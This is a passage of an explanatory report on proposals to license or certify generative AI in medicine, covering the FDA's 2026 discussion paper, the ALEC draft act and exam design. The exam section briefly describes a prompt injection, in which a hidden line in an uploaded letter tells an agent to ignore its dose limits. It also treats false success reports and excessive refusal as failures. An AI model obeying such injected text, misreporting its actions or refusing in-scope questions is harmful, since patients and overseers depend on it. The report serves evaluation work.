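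In their editorial, Rittenberg and colleagues are sympathetic to licensing generative models but see gaps in the proposal. Someone would have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it, so some central regulation would probably remain. The proposal also leaves unclear who would be responsible for the treatment an AI recommends. Rittenberg and colleagues are also not sure that a body similar to a medical board, which is well placed to license people, could develop the expertise to license AI.

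They do find the comparison with clinicians apt in one respect. Generative models work with probabilities, so they can make humanlike errors, such as those caused by missing knowledge or a lapse of judgment. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, is more doubtful. McCoy told Medscape that a model's answers may look human while the process behind them is nothing like human thought, and that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. McCoy therefore wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board exams.

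This disagreement matters for staged certification because, if a model's abilities are more uneven than a doctor's, examiners need a larger sample and supervisors need to watch more kinds of case. The forbidden options that language models chose on the Japanese licensing exam support McCoy on this point. They suggest that an AI exam should not simply copy a human one, though they are no reason to give up on exams.

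McCoy also warns against demanding perfection from AI when human care is full of errors, and expects safeguards to develop bit by bit, some through malpractice lawsuits. If that is right, courts may decide parts of the certification scheme before any licensing board exists.

### Oversight by a national board

Patel and Blumenthal returned to the idea in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that, besides the impossibility of testing every interaction, they now stressed that testing before sale cannot capture everything a generative tool will do afterwards.

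The stages Patel and Blumenthal propose also appear in their 2024 article. A tool could take the certification exams that human clinicians take and work under expert clinicians in something like a residency. It could then be retrained and recertified over time. Patel and Blumenthal want AI to meet the standards that clinicians must meet before practicing independently, though they say physician certification is not a "literal blueprint".

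They describe the scheme as "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism". But one of the bodies they suggest for running it, a national board with public and private members, would have the power to certify AI tools and withdraw certification. Such a board would look much like a regulator to a company that lost its certificate, at least if hospitals or insurers required one.

Patel has a direct interest in the outcome as Google's senior director of global digital health strategy and regulatory matters. Google develops medical AI, including the diagnostic chatbot AMIE, and could gain from a route that suits general-purpose models better than device review does. But the FDA shares the concern about untestable inputs, so Patel's job is more a reason to be careful about who writes the exams and who pays for them than a reason to reject the argument.

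Patel and Blumenthal leave both matters open. They note that the scheme would need extensive research, funding from public-private partnerships, and organisations with enough medical and technical skill to train the tools. They also do not settle whether the FDA or a new board should run it.

Chevon Rariy, a physician who sits on the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, welcomed the approach when Craven asked about it, but thought it unrealistic to ask already overstretched clinicians to supervise an AI by auditing everything it produces. Rariy also wants testing to reach community clinics, home care and online visits as well as academic hospitals. That would make the results more representative, but it would also put the supervised stage in places where senior doctors have the least time to spare.

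### A licence for autonomous systems

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* to license AI that works without a clinician checking each case. They argued that the shortage of doctors creates urgent demand for autonomous AI, while the risks of clinical decisions call for a new kind of regulation. Hodges (2026) reproduces this opening argument in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*.

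Bergman described how this might work in an interview with Penn LDI. The example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the USMLE and any relevant specialty board exams, and must do at least as well as the median human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic for a supervised period. It has to perform adequately over a set number of patients, and human clinicians review the cases.
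3. It receives a licence for defined work in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

Patients who now wait weeks or drive for hours for care could have an online visit in which the AI takes a full history and works through the problem. The AI might resolve routine cases during the visit and would refer anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

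Bergman sees two ways for AI to ease the shortage. It can help existing clinicians see more patients, but the number of clinicians limits this approach, and it may worsen burnout. Or it can handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision, which Bergman calls the only path that expands capacity. That claim is too strong, because if AI cut the time a doctor spends on each visit by a third, 100 doctors could do the work of 150. Bergman is right that such gains have a ceiling, and they don't help a clinic that has no doctor.

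The design would also be difficult to apply in the rural example, because a clinic without physicians has nobody on site to review the AI's cases during the supervised period. Doctors elsewhere could review them remotely, but they are in short supply too. If the resulting licence still requires a clinician for every prescription, the clinic will continue to need one for much of its ordinary care.

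Bergman wants each health system to test an AI on its own patients, even if the AI is licensed, and cites the history of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. That history showed that good results reported by a vendor may not hold in another hospital. In the interview, Bergman does not give the number of supervised patients or define adequate performance. A body representing several professions would set the competency standards later.

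### The designs compared

Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* describes growing calls for licensing. However, the proposals are not all independent of one another. Blumenthal and Patel wrote two of them. Bressman and Bergman are both senior fellows at Penn LDI, and Bergman and colleagues explicitly endorse Bressman's approach.

The table covers the proposals that set out stages. For Freyer and colleagues, it shows only their long-term option. A dash means that summaries of the proposal give no detail on that point.

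| Proposal | Entry test | Supervised stage | Scope | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Patel, 2024 | Tests based on licensing exams | Advises on real cases while senior doctors correct it | – | Both stages again after every upgrade |
| Freyer and colleagues, 2025 | – | Structured training | Autonomy grows with proven safety and performance | – |
| Bressman and colleagues, 2025 | Technical tests of set competencies | Pilot in accredited health systems | Listed functions, patients and degree of autonomy, plus local privileges | Updated benchmarks every year and reports on clinical performance |
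| Patel and Blumenthal, 2026 | Clinicians' certification exams | Work under expert clinicians | – | Retraining and recertification over time |
| Bergman and colleagues, 2026 | USMLE and relevant board exams | Set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Defined work in a particular setting | Every one or two years |

The designs are most alike in the supervised stage and differ more in what would trigger a new test. Blumenthal and Patel's 2024 rule would require one when the model changes, whereas Bressman's and Bergman's would require one mainly at set intervals. With yearly tests, a harmful update could go undetected for months, although monitoring might catch it sooner. Testing every update before release would catch it but could be too slow and expensive.

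Bressman and Bergman also differ over what receives the licence. Bressman's core licence attaches to the base model, and hospitals then decide how to use it. Bergman would license a specific AI for specific work in a specific setting. In a comment on a White House order about reviewing powerful AI models before release, Bergman said that such reviews examine the model, while the risk to patients arises where the model is used. Bergman's version comes closer to measuring that risk, but taken literally it would require a separate supervised residency at each clinic, which few small clinics could manage. In a workable scheme, one residency might cover a group of similar clinics, and each clinic would then carry out a shorter local check.

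### Replacing or supplementing device law

The proposal by Bergman and colleagues comes closest to replacing the device rules, at least for autonomous systems. They consider the existing frameworks unsuited to adaptive, general-purpose AI and want Congress to create a federal licensing office. Bressman and colleagues present licensing as an alternative to the FDA's current pathways but would still have the agency assess products before release, which would spare developers from applying to 50 state authorities. Bressman has since said that either the FDA or a new office could run a central scheme.

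Freyer and colleagues would keep the device rules and add other routes alongside them. Patel and Blumenthal say that generative AI is not a traditional medical device, but they describe the scheme as oversight rather than regulation, which leaves its legal effect unclear. A professional certificate cannot by itself override federal law, so unless Congress or the FDA acted, a company could still need clearance to sell a certified diagnostic system. The FDA could, for example, use its enforcement discretion and decline to enforce some device requirements for certified systems.

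Many tools already in use have had little device review for a licence to replace, so the licence would be their first formal check of competence. The 2016 law that exempted some decision-support software was meant for low-risk products, but Awesome Capital reports that nearly all clinical AI platforms now place themselves in that category. Dattani reports that Bressman and colleagues think general-purpose language models used in practice probably meet the legal definition of a device but remain largely unregulated.

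Rittenberg and colleagues suggest device rules for many single-purpose tools and a more flexible approach for generative AI. This division is the most practical starting point. A chest X-ray detector could stay under the device rules, while a chatbot that answers any clinical question would fall under the more flexible approach. Software that drafts full radiology reports would be harder to place, because it does one job but might have to describe almost any disease visible on a scan. Regulators would need a rule for such cases, or companies would choose whichever route was easier.

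### Assistants or independent practitioners

The proposals also differ on how independent a certified system should become. Bressman's design is mainly for assistants but would allow some autonomy for lower-risk functions. Patel and Blumenthal refer to the standards for independent practice, and Freyer's long-term option would let an agent earn autonomy gradually. Bergman and colleagues see autonomy as the purpose of the licence.

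A perspective essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 supported the more ambitious view. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors and AI working together. The studies the magazine describes include one in which AMIE did better than physicians in simulated exams and another in which ChatGPT o3 led in diagnosing complex cases. If the argument holds for ordinary care, the supervised stage could make treatment worse, because doctors would sometimes overrule correct decisions.

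Results of that kind do not yet justify skipping supervision. An autonomous system still depends on the patient to describe symptoms and act on advice, and the Oxford participants often did both badly even with capable models. The essay's argument also applies only where AI is *consistently* better, which a certifier would have to establish separately for each task. Supervised practice is one way to establish this, particularly if supervisors record their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

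The intended degree of independence affects every earlier stage of certification. An assistant should be tested with the clinicians who will use it, since they may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. If the system is autonomous, it has to be tested without clinicians, and the tests must also show that it hands cases over when it should. According to DHInsights, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper allows for both approaches, depending on how the tool is used.

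## Deciding what the certificate covers

A certifier first has to decide what to name on the certificate. Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot for heart patients on a foundation model rented from a large AI company. The start-up writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every question (the *prompt*), connects the model to a library of treatment guidelines, and adds filters that block some answers. A telehealth company runs the chatbot as a service. The certificate could name the model, the finished chatbot, or the telehealth company.

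### Model, product or operator

Bressman and colleagues would license the base model, with a stated scope. Most of the chatbot's information about drugs and disease comes from that model, and dozens of other products may use the same one. Examining the model once would spare each product's maker from repeating the work, which would help small companies most. Also, only the model's developer can retrain it if examiners find a dangerous gap.

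A product can still do worse than its model. If the start-up prompts the model to give short answers, the chatbot may leave out a warning that the model gave when examiners tested it alone.

The FDA's discussion paper therefore proposes evaluating "the final user-facing device, as configured", rather than the foundation model by itself. The quotation comes from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. This approach tests what patients will use, but every device maker has to do its own testing, often on a model it knows little about. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers could give the agency confidential information, though each maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective.

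Hospitals and doctors also want the burden to fall on technology companies. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told the FDA the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Their position doesn't settle which company should do the evaluation when one made the model and another made the product.

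The third option is to license the operator. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and businesses that writes model bills for states to copy, has posted a draft that would do this, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The act would create a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which it defines as a corporate or legal entity licensed to operate clinical AI services. Unlike software, a company can buy insurance, appoint a doctor to oversee the service and lose its licence. The operator can also see what happens to patients and switch the service off.

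A well-run company can still operate a poor system, so the draft also requires the service to meet published safety benchmarks. Operators must keep a copy of every version of their system for two years, including its prompts and decision logic, so that the state can replay a patient's case. But the rule exempts components that the operator can't access, such as general-purpose language models. An auditor investigating a dangerous answer from the heart chatbot could replay the rest of the system, but not the language model that wrote the answer.

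Competence is best tested on the finished product, since a product can do badly even when its model or the company behind it does well. Someone also has to be accountable for how the product is used. A workable certificate would name a product in a particular configuration, record its model version, and require a licensed operator. Test results for the model alone could support an application but shouldn't replace tests of the product.

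### The status of the FDA's paper

The Digital Health Center of Excellence in the FDA's device centre issued the discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions and, according to Innolitics, cites three of the proposals for staged certification (Patel and Blumenthal, Bergman and colleagues, and Freyer and colleagues). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying that clinicians' credentialing inspired its approach only "at a high level", and that it would adapt the idea to device law.

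The paper is a request for comment, and the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence companies should submit. The agency also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, while some of those for monitoring after sale may need new legal authority.

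Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500. Binding rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. Meanwhile the agency made policy case by case, and authorised its first change control plans in 2020. The first few generative devices the FDA clears may likewise show companies what it wants.

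### The FDA's risk grid

The paper proposes to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis describes what the function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- **Informational, non-directive.** The software might give a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke as a score.
- **Informational, action-directing.** It might strongly recommend going to an emergency department.
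- **Action-taking, supervised.** It might prescribe a drug or start a set of clinical orders, with a health professional overseeing it.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous.** It does the same kind of work with no professional overseeing it.

The other axis, from limited to severe, describes the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Software that only supplies information can still rank high, as when it advises whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust basal insulin, the long-acting kind that many people with diabetes inject daily. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, which can cause fatal bleeding if the diagnosis is wrong.

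Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, a more independent system is riskier because fewer people can catch its mistakes. Neither axis measures how often the system makes mistakes. A certifier can therefore use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, but not to judge whether a particular product is any good.

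Some features could move a function up the grid. The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It asks a similar question about tools for generalists rather than specialists. It is also considering a higher place for software that takes measurements or processes signals, because users often can't check the result. For tools that decide whether a patient needs urgent care, the agency counts errors in both directions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that missing an emergency delays care, while sending too many people to hospital causes anxiety, wastes resources and eventually erodes trust.

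Covington notes that the grid doesn't establish whether a company's software counts as a device, how a place on the grid translates into Class I, II or III, or how much testing each region would require.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but argues that neither companies nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. Two makers might describe similar products differently. If a small difference in description led to a much heavier regulatory burden, companies would design products to avoid crossing the boundary rather than to address the risk. The complaint is fair, although the Chamber's members include device makers and model developers, who have an interest in lighter rules. The Chamber asks for worked examples from many fields of medicine, which would help reviewers at least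 as much as companies.

The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that collects points for a patient to raise at the next appointment with one that recommends changing a drug dose now. The first is clearly less risky, but that is because a doctor will see its output before anyone acts on it, which is close to the FDA's own reason for worrying about patients who have nobody to check an answer.

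### The ALEC draft's roles, conditions and levels

The ALEC draft has no legal force. It would become ALEC's model policy only if the board approved it, and it would become law only in states whose legislatures passed it. But it is much more specific about who would need permission than the FDA's paper is.

The draft sorts clinical AI by two features. The first is its role. *Informational* AI provides information without suggesting a specific clinical action. *Advisory* AI analyses a patient's data and offers possible diagnoses or treatments, but the clinician or patient decides. *Supervised autonomous* AI carries out a diagnosis or treatment plan while a licensed human can intervene. *Fully autonomous* AI does the same with no human supervising each case.

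The second feature is the patient's condition, which the draft sorts into five categories: preventive, chronic, non-critical, critical and time-sensitive. The category depends on what was reasonably known when the patient sought help, so crushing chest pain is time-sensitive even if it later turns out to be a strained muscle.

Role and condition together determine whether the operator needs a licence:

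| Role | Preventive | Chronic or non-critical | Critical or time-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Advisory | Exempt | Exempt | L1, if people rely on it in place of clinical judgment |
| Supervised autonomous | L2, but only if it issues orders for drugs, tests or devices | L2 | L2 |
| Fully autonomous | L3 | L3 | L3 |

L1, L2 and L3 are autonomy levels attached to the licence. A further level, L0, is for operators of exempt systems who choose to be licensed anyway, for instance to bill for the service separately. Operators at L2 and L3 may have their systems order prescription drugs other than controlled substances. An operator can ask to move up a level if safety data show that its system does at least as well as human clinicians.

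Each licence also has a class. Class B is for services whose legal basis is FDA authorisation, and Class C is for therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis. Class A covers services that don't rely on FDA authorisation. The draft treats these as professional care regulated by the state, not as commercial devices, but weakens this bold claim by adding that it doesn't authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA considered a Class A system an unauthorised device, a state licence would probably not protect the company that sold it.

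Some of the definitions also conflict. The draft defines advisory AI as AI whose output does not substitute for independent clinical judgment, yet it requires an L1 licence only when people rely on advisory AI as a substitute. Under a strict reading, almost nothing could qualify for L1. The drafters presumably meant the definition to describe how the system is supposed to work and the licence rule to describe how people use it, but a company that wanted to avoid a licence could argue otherwise.

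### Three systems under both schemes

The two schemes often lead to different results. The table applies their rules to an agent that renews blood-pressure prescriptions, a chatbot that advises patients about chest pain, and a system that takes a patient's history before a doctor's appointment.

| System | FDA grid | ALEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription agent | Action-taking, with consequences that vary by patient | L2 if a clinician supervises, otherwise L3 |
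| Chest-pain chatbot | Informational but action-directing, with severe consequences | Probably L1, possibly L3 or exempt |
| History-taker | Non-directive, and possibly not a device | Exempt, or L0 by choice |

**The prescription agent** counts as taking action under both schemes. For a patient whose blood pressure has been stable for years, a mistaken renewal may do little harm before the next check-up. But renewing an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, for a woman who has become pregnant could seriously injure the fetus. The FDA's grid would therefore require a judgment about which patients the agent serves. The ALEC draft would not, because it requires a licence for any system that orders drugs, regardless of whether high blood pressure counts as a chronic condition or its treatment as preventive care.

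**The chest-pain chatbot** is close to one of the FDA's own examples, and it ranks high on the consequences axis. Its level in the ALEC draft is much less certain. It looks like advisory AI for a time-sensitive condition, which is L1. But the draft also lists independent triage as a function of fully autonomous AI, and telling a patient at home whether to call an ambulance is triage in the ordinary sense, which suggests L3. The company might instead claim that the chatbot is merely informational and therefore exempt, if it only explains that chest pain with sweating may mean a heart attack and that heart attacks need treatment within minutes. That explanation doesn't literally suggest any action, but few people would stay at home after reading it. The FDA's approach handles this better, because the agency would judge the output by its substance and would not accept that adding "talk to your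 doctor" makes it less directive.

**The history-taker** faces the lightest requirements under both schemes. Hall Render notes that some uses of AI for clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's authority, and the ALEC draft excludes documentation aids that don't materially influence a patient's care. But a history can greatly influence care. If the system fails to ask whether the pain spreads to the left arm, the doctor may never know the question was missed. Measurement software is similarly hard for its users to check, so there is a reasonable argument for moving history-takers up the consequences axis as well.

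The FDA's grid and the ALEC draft conflict most clearly over advice about chronic illness. Advice to a patient on adjusting insulin ranks high on the FDA's grid because a wrong dose can kill. Under the ALEC draft, a chatbot giving the same advice would be advisory AI for a chronic condition, and its operator would need no licence unless the patient was already in danger. The draft also puts a system that autonomously treats strep throat at the same level, L3, as one that treats strokes, although the state could restrict the two differently. The FDA's grid handles both cases correctly. But nobody yet knows what a place on the grid would require of a company, whereas the ALEC draft at least shows operators which categories need a licence.

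### Keeping a generalist system within its scope

Both schemes assume that someone can say in advance what a system does. The ALEC table is especially hard to apply to a chatbot that answers any question. The chatbot is exempt while it advises on a rash, but its operator may need a licence as soon as a user mentions chest pain. The operator would have to get a licence for everything or make sure the chatbot never advised on an emergency.

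A single conversation can also cross a boundary gradually. A patient might ask the prescription agent whether her blood-pressure drug can cause a cough, a request for information. She then says that the cough keeps her awake, and the agent replies that it usually stops when people change drugs. When she asks about tonight's tablet, the agent tells her that missing one dose rarely matters. It has now influenced her treatment without using the word "should". Hall Render reports that the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum, and an answer can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal. For this reason, the agency is considering assessing whole, realistic conversations, and staying within scope is one of the abilities it would test.

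The ALEC draft limits a licensed service to acts consistent with its validated specifications, training data, intended use and performance. Training data would hardly limit a system built on a general-purpose language model, which has probably been trained on text about every field of medicine. The limit would have to come mostly from the intended use, which the company writes itself. But the draft also counts a service as clinical AI if people *reasonably use* it to perform clinical functions independently, so a company couldn't avoid that classification simply by marketing its chatbot as educational. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a similar concern in the FDA's paper about conversational tools that begin with general information.

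Stricter filters solve only part of the problem. If the prescription agent refused to discuss anything except renewals, it would ignore a patient who mentioned chest pain halfway through. Innolitics reports that the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure. A certificate therefore needs to specify both the work the system may do and the situations outside that work which it must recognise and hand over to a human. Those situations will usually cover far more of medicine than the permitted work, so even an agent that does one job needs a fairly broad examination.

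### UpDoc, a language model inside a fixed protocol

A maker can avoid much of this difficulty by using a language model for the conversation but not for the clinical decisions. UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, appears to work this way. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, according to Innolitics. The company announced a clearance only on 25 June 2026. It described the product as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

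FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows how the product divides the work. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A "Conversation Service" handles the exchange, and the software calculates the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the consultancy Innolitics, concludes from the summary and the company's patents that the language model turns speech into structured data, while a separate clinical algorithm works out the dose.

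Suppose the clinician's rule adds two units of insulin if the average morning reading over three days is above 130. When a patient says "it was one-forty again today", the model records the number, but it can't decide that three units would be better. It could still mishear 114 as 140, so the protocol protects the patient from bad medical reasoning but not from every error in the conversation.

UpDoc went through the ordinary 510(k) route. The FDA classified it as a drug dose calculator, in Class II, and compared it with an older insulin product called d-Nav. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. It doesn't mention a language model or report a separate test of one. The agency also approved a change control plan that lets the company add features such as Spanish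 and Mandarin, as long as the dosing logic stays *deterministic* (the same inputs always produce the same dose). The plan treats new languages as improvements to the user interface, but a language model that understands English well may make more mistakes in another language.

The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised no generative device, which seems to conflict with UpDoc's claim to be first. They could both be right if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface. The decision summary doesn't address the question, which fits that explanation, but the agency doesn't appear to have confirmed it.

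Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents UpDoc's narrow scope and preset clinical limits as the direction the FDA is heading. That may be true for products that can work within a protocol. A doctor can write a rule for adjusting insulin, but nobody can write one for every question a patient might ask a general medical chatbot, so UpDoc's clearance is a poor precedent for a system that has to make its own clinical judgments.

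## Building the examination

A certification pathway would begin with an examination that involves no patients. The FDA calls this stage *benchmarking*, and Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) likens it to a board exam. According to *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR, the term refers to well-defined, published and reusable tests that measure performance at a particular time. Companies could add tests written for their own devices.

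The FDA proposes ten elements for this examination, and Innolitics lists what each should test. Three concern safety, four concern clinical proficiency, and two concern generalizability, meaning whether the device performs as well when the patient or the wording changes. The tenth applies only to agents. Examiners would choose the elements that suit a device's intended use and risk.

Suppose a company wants to certify an agent that renews and adjusts blood-pressure prescriptions by text message. All ten elements would apply to it.

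### Safety

The first safety element is recognising an emergency and escalating it, which means handing the case to a human clinician or to urgent care. In a test conversation, a patient asks to renew her lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. Two messages later she mentions her lips feel puffy, and then that her voice has gone hoarse. ACE inhibitors occasionally cause swelling that can close the airway, so the agent should send her to emergency care at once. Examiners would count the messages before the agent escalates, because the FDA is interested in how long escalation takes as a case develops. They might also have the patient say it's probably something she ate, to see whether the agent agrees in order to reassure her.

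An agent could pass every question of this kind by sending everyone to hospital, so the exam also needs matching cases where that is the wrong answer. For example, a dry cough is a common and usually harmless side effect of lisinopril, and an agent that calls an ambulance for it fails the question.

The exam should score missed emergencies and unnecessary escalations separately. An agent that catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly escalates 10% of other cases would make 15 mistakes in an exam with 100 emergencies and 100 ordinary cases, which looks tolerable. Among 1,000 real patients, of whom 20 have an emergency, the same agent would catch 19 and send another 98 to hospital unnecessarily.

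The second element is staying within scope under pressure. A user might tell the agent that he will lose his job unless it prescribes his painkillers, or upload a pharmacy letter with a hidden line telling the agent to ignore its dose limits, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The agent fails if it complies, but it also fails if it refuses questions it should answer. If a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets, "I can only discuss renewals" is a wrong answer, because ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure and the question is therefore within scope.

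The third element covers calibration, uncertainty and deferring to clinicians. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A frail 88-year-old woman might ask the agent what her blood pressure should be. A good reply would say that guidelines have differed on the target for such patients and refer her to her doctor. The FDA regards false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure, so a reply that gives one number as settled fact would fail even if a respected guideline recommends that number.

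Examiners can also test calibration by asking the agent how sure it is of each answer. If it says it is 90% sure of each of 200 answers, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, a clinician who trusts the stated confidence will check too few of them.

### Clinical proficiency

The test of clinical knowledge comes closest to an ordinary medical exam. It covers current guidelines, drug interactions, contraindications and special groups such as pregnant women. In one case, the patient's drug list might include spironolactone, just started by another doctor. Spironolactone and lisinopril both raise potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the agent should ask for a recent blood test before renewing the lisinopril, and it fails if it renews without one.

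To test information gathering, a case must include facts that the agent learns only by asking. For example, a patient who takes blood pressure tablets reports a reading of 165/100. She has a cold and has been taking a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure, but she won't mention it unless asked. An agent that immediately raises her dose fails because it has settled on an explanation too early, even though a higher dose is sometimes the right response to such a reading.

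Quantitative questions test doses, unit conversions and whether the system notices implausible values. Doctors often estimate kidney function from the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine)

The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance from age, weight and serum creatinine, with the result multiplied by 0.85 for women. An 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has an estimated clearance of about 30 mL a minute, just low enough to halve the usual starting dose of lisinopril. If she gives her weight as 110, meaning pounds, and the agent reads it as kilograms, the estimate rises to 65 and the agent prescribes the full dose. The item has one right answer, so a script can mark it.

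Communication is harder to mark. The FDA's concerns include health literacy, empathy, coercive language and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. "You will have a stroke if you skip these" would lose marks for coercion. A patient can correct a wrong reading if the message tells her which one the agent used, but she is more likely to trust a bare instruction. Physicians can judge tone but are poor at predicting what a layperson will misread, so examiners could have volunteers read each message and write down what they would do next.

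### Generalizability and agents

The first generalizability element covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility. Examiners put the same case to the agent several times, then reword it, change the order of the facts, or place it at the end of a long conversation. The agent fails if its advice changes in a way that matters to the patient. The Oxford participants who described the same bleed around the brain got opposite advice, which is a failure of this kind.

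Subgroup testing repeats cases for people who differ in age, sex, ethnicity, dialect, accent or literacy, because an overall score can hide a serious gap. If 50 of 1,000 questions involve patients with limited English, the agent could get 80% of those right and still score 95% overall. Fifty questions are too few to measure the gap well, because chance alone could move that 80% by about 11 points either way. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about four points. A more efficient method is to use matched pairs, in which the examiner writes one case twice, once in standard English and once as a less fluent patient might put it. Any consistent difference in the advice must then come from the wording.

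For agents, the FDA adds planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before anything irreversible. The blood-pressure agent might send a prescription to a simulated pharmacy and get an error message even though the order went through. It should check the order's status before resending it, because otherwise the patient could receive two sets of tablets. The agent would also fail if it told the patient that everything went smoothly.

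### A common examination or one for each device

Innolitics welcomes the idea of a shared exam because FDA reviewers could then compare scores across devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to testing broad "competency", a word it says implies humanlike ability, and wants tests of the specific tasks in a device's intended use. But its example tasks include gathering information, choosing treatments and recognising when to escalate, which are also on the FDA's list. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a pass entitles a company to claim, and the Chamber is right that passing on blood-pressure cases is weak evidence of skill in general medicine. A common core on safety, with a separate module for each device's tasks, would address most of both sides' concerns.

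Lenz doubts that the scheme is new. She sees benchmarking and the clinical stage after it as essentially verification and validation, the checks every device maker already does to show that a product meets its specification and its users' needs. Her more serious criticism is that makers normally derive their pass criteria from written design requirements, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write these for a device whose outputs vary. A team of doctors could list most of the requirements for the blood-pressure agent, but only a sample of those for a chatbot that answers any medical question, so the quality of the chatbot's exam would be limited by which requirements they chose.

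### Public and secret questions

Publishing the questions lets companies see what examiners want and lets outsiders find faulty answer keys, as with the doubtful liver-test question in MedQA. But published questions can also end up in models' training data. The FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks, and asks whether qualified third parties could keep *sequestered* datasets, which developers never see.

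Exam questions are harder to keep secret from a software company than from medical students. A student may remember a handful of questions, but an examiner testing a commercial model usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep an exact copy. It might do so without intending to cheat, simply because it logs all traffic. Contracts could forbid keeping copies, or examiners could run the model on their own computers, although few leading developers would hand a model over. Without such protection, examiners should assume that a question is secret only the first time they use it.

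Each sitting would then need mostly new questions, and templates can supply some of them. An examiner can turn the kidney-function item into a new question by changing the patient's age, weight and creatinine, then using the formula to calculate the new answer. But a developer can also train a model on the template, so physicians would still have to write new kinds of case. Examiners could publish the topics and a few sample questions beforehand, and release each set of questions after use so that others could check the answer key.

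### Conversations and attacks

Examiners usually test conversation with a simulated patient that has a sheet of facts and reveals them only when asked, because the agent may ask something the author of a fixed script didn't foresee. The FDA is open to virtual patients and other synthetic data but asks how companies should account for how these differ from real patients and data. Because the simulated patients in the Oxford study did unrealistically well, examiners could instruct theirs to be vague and to leave things out, then check the conversations against real transcripts.

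*Adversarial* prompts, which try to make the system misbehave, go out of date fastest. Once developers know a set of attacks, they can block them without fixing the underlying weakness. Part of this test should therefore be live, with skilled people trying to break the system for a set number of hours. But the result depends on who is attacking, so systems that faced different testers are hard to compare.

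### Why one run is not enough

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a system has a 95% chance of answering an item correctly, and each run is independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Chance of a right answer on one run | Chance of five right answers in five runs |
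|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

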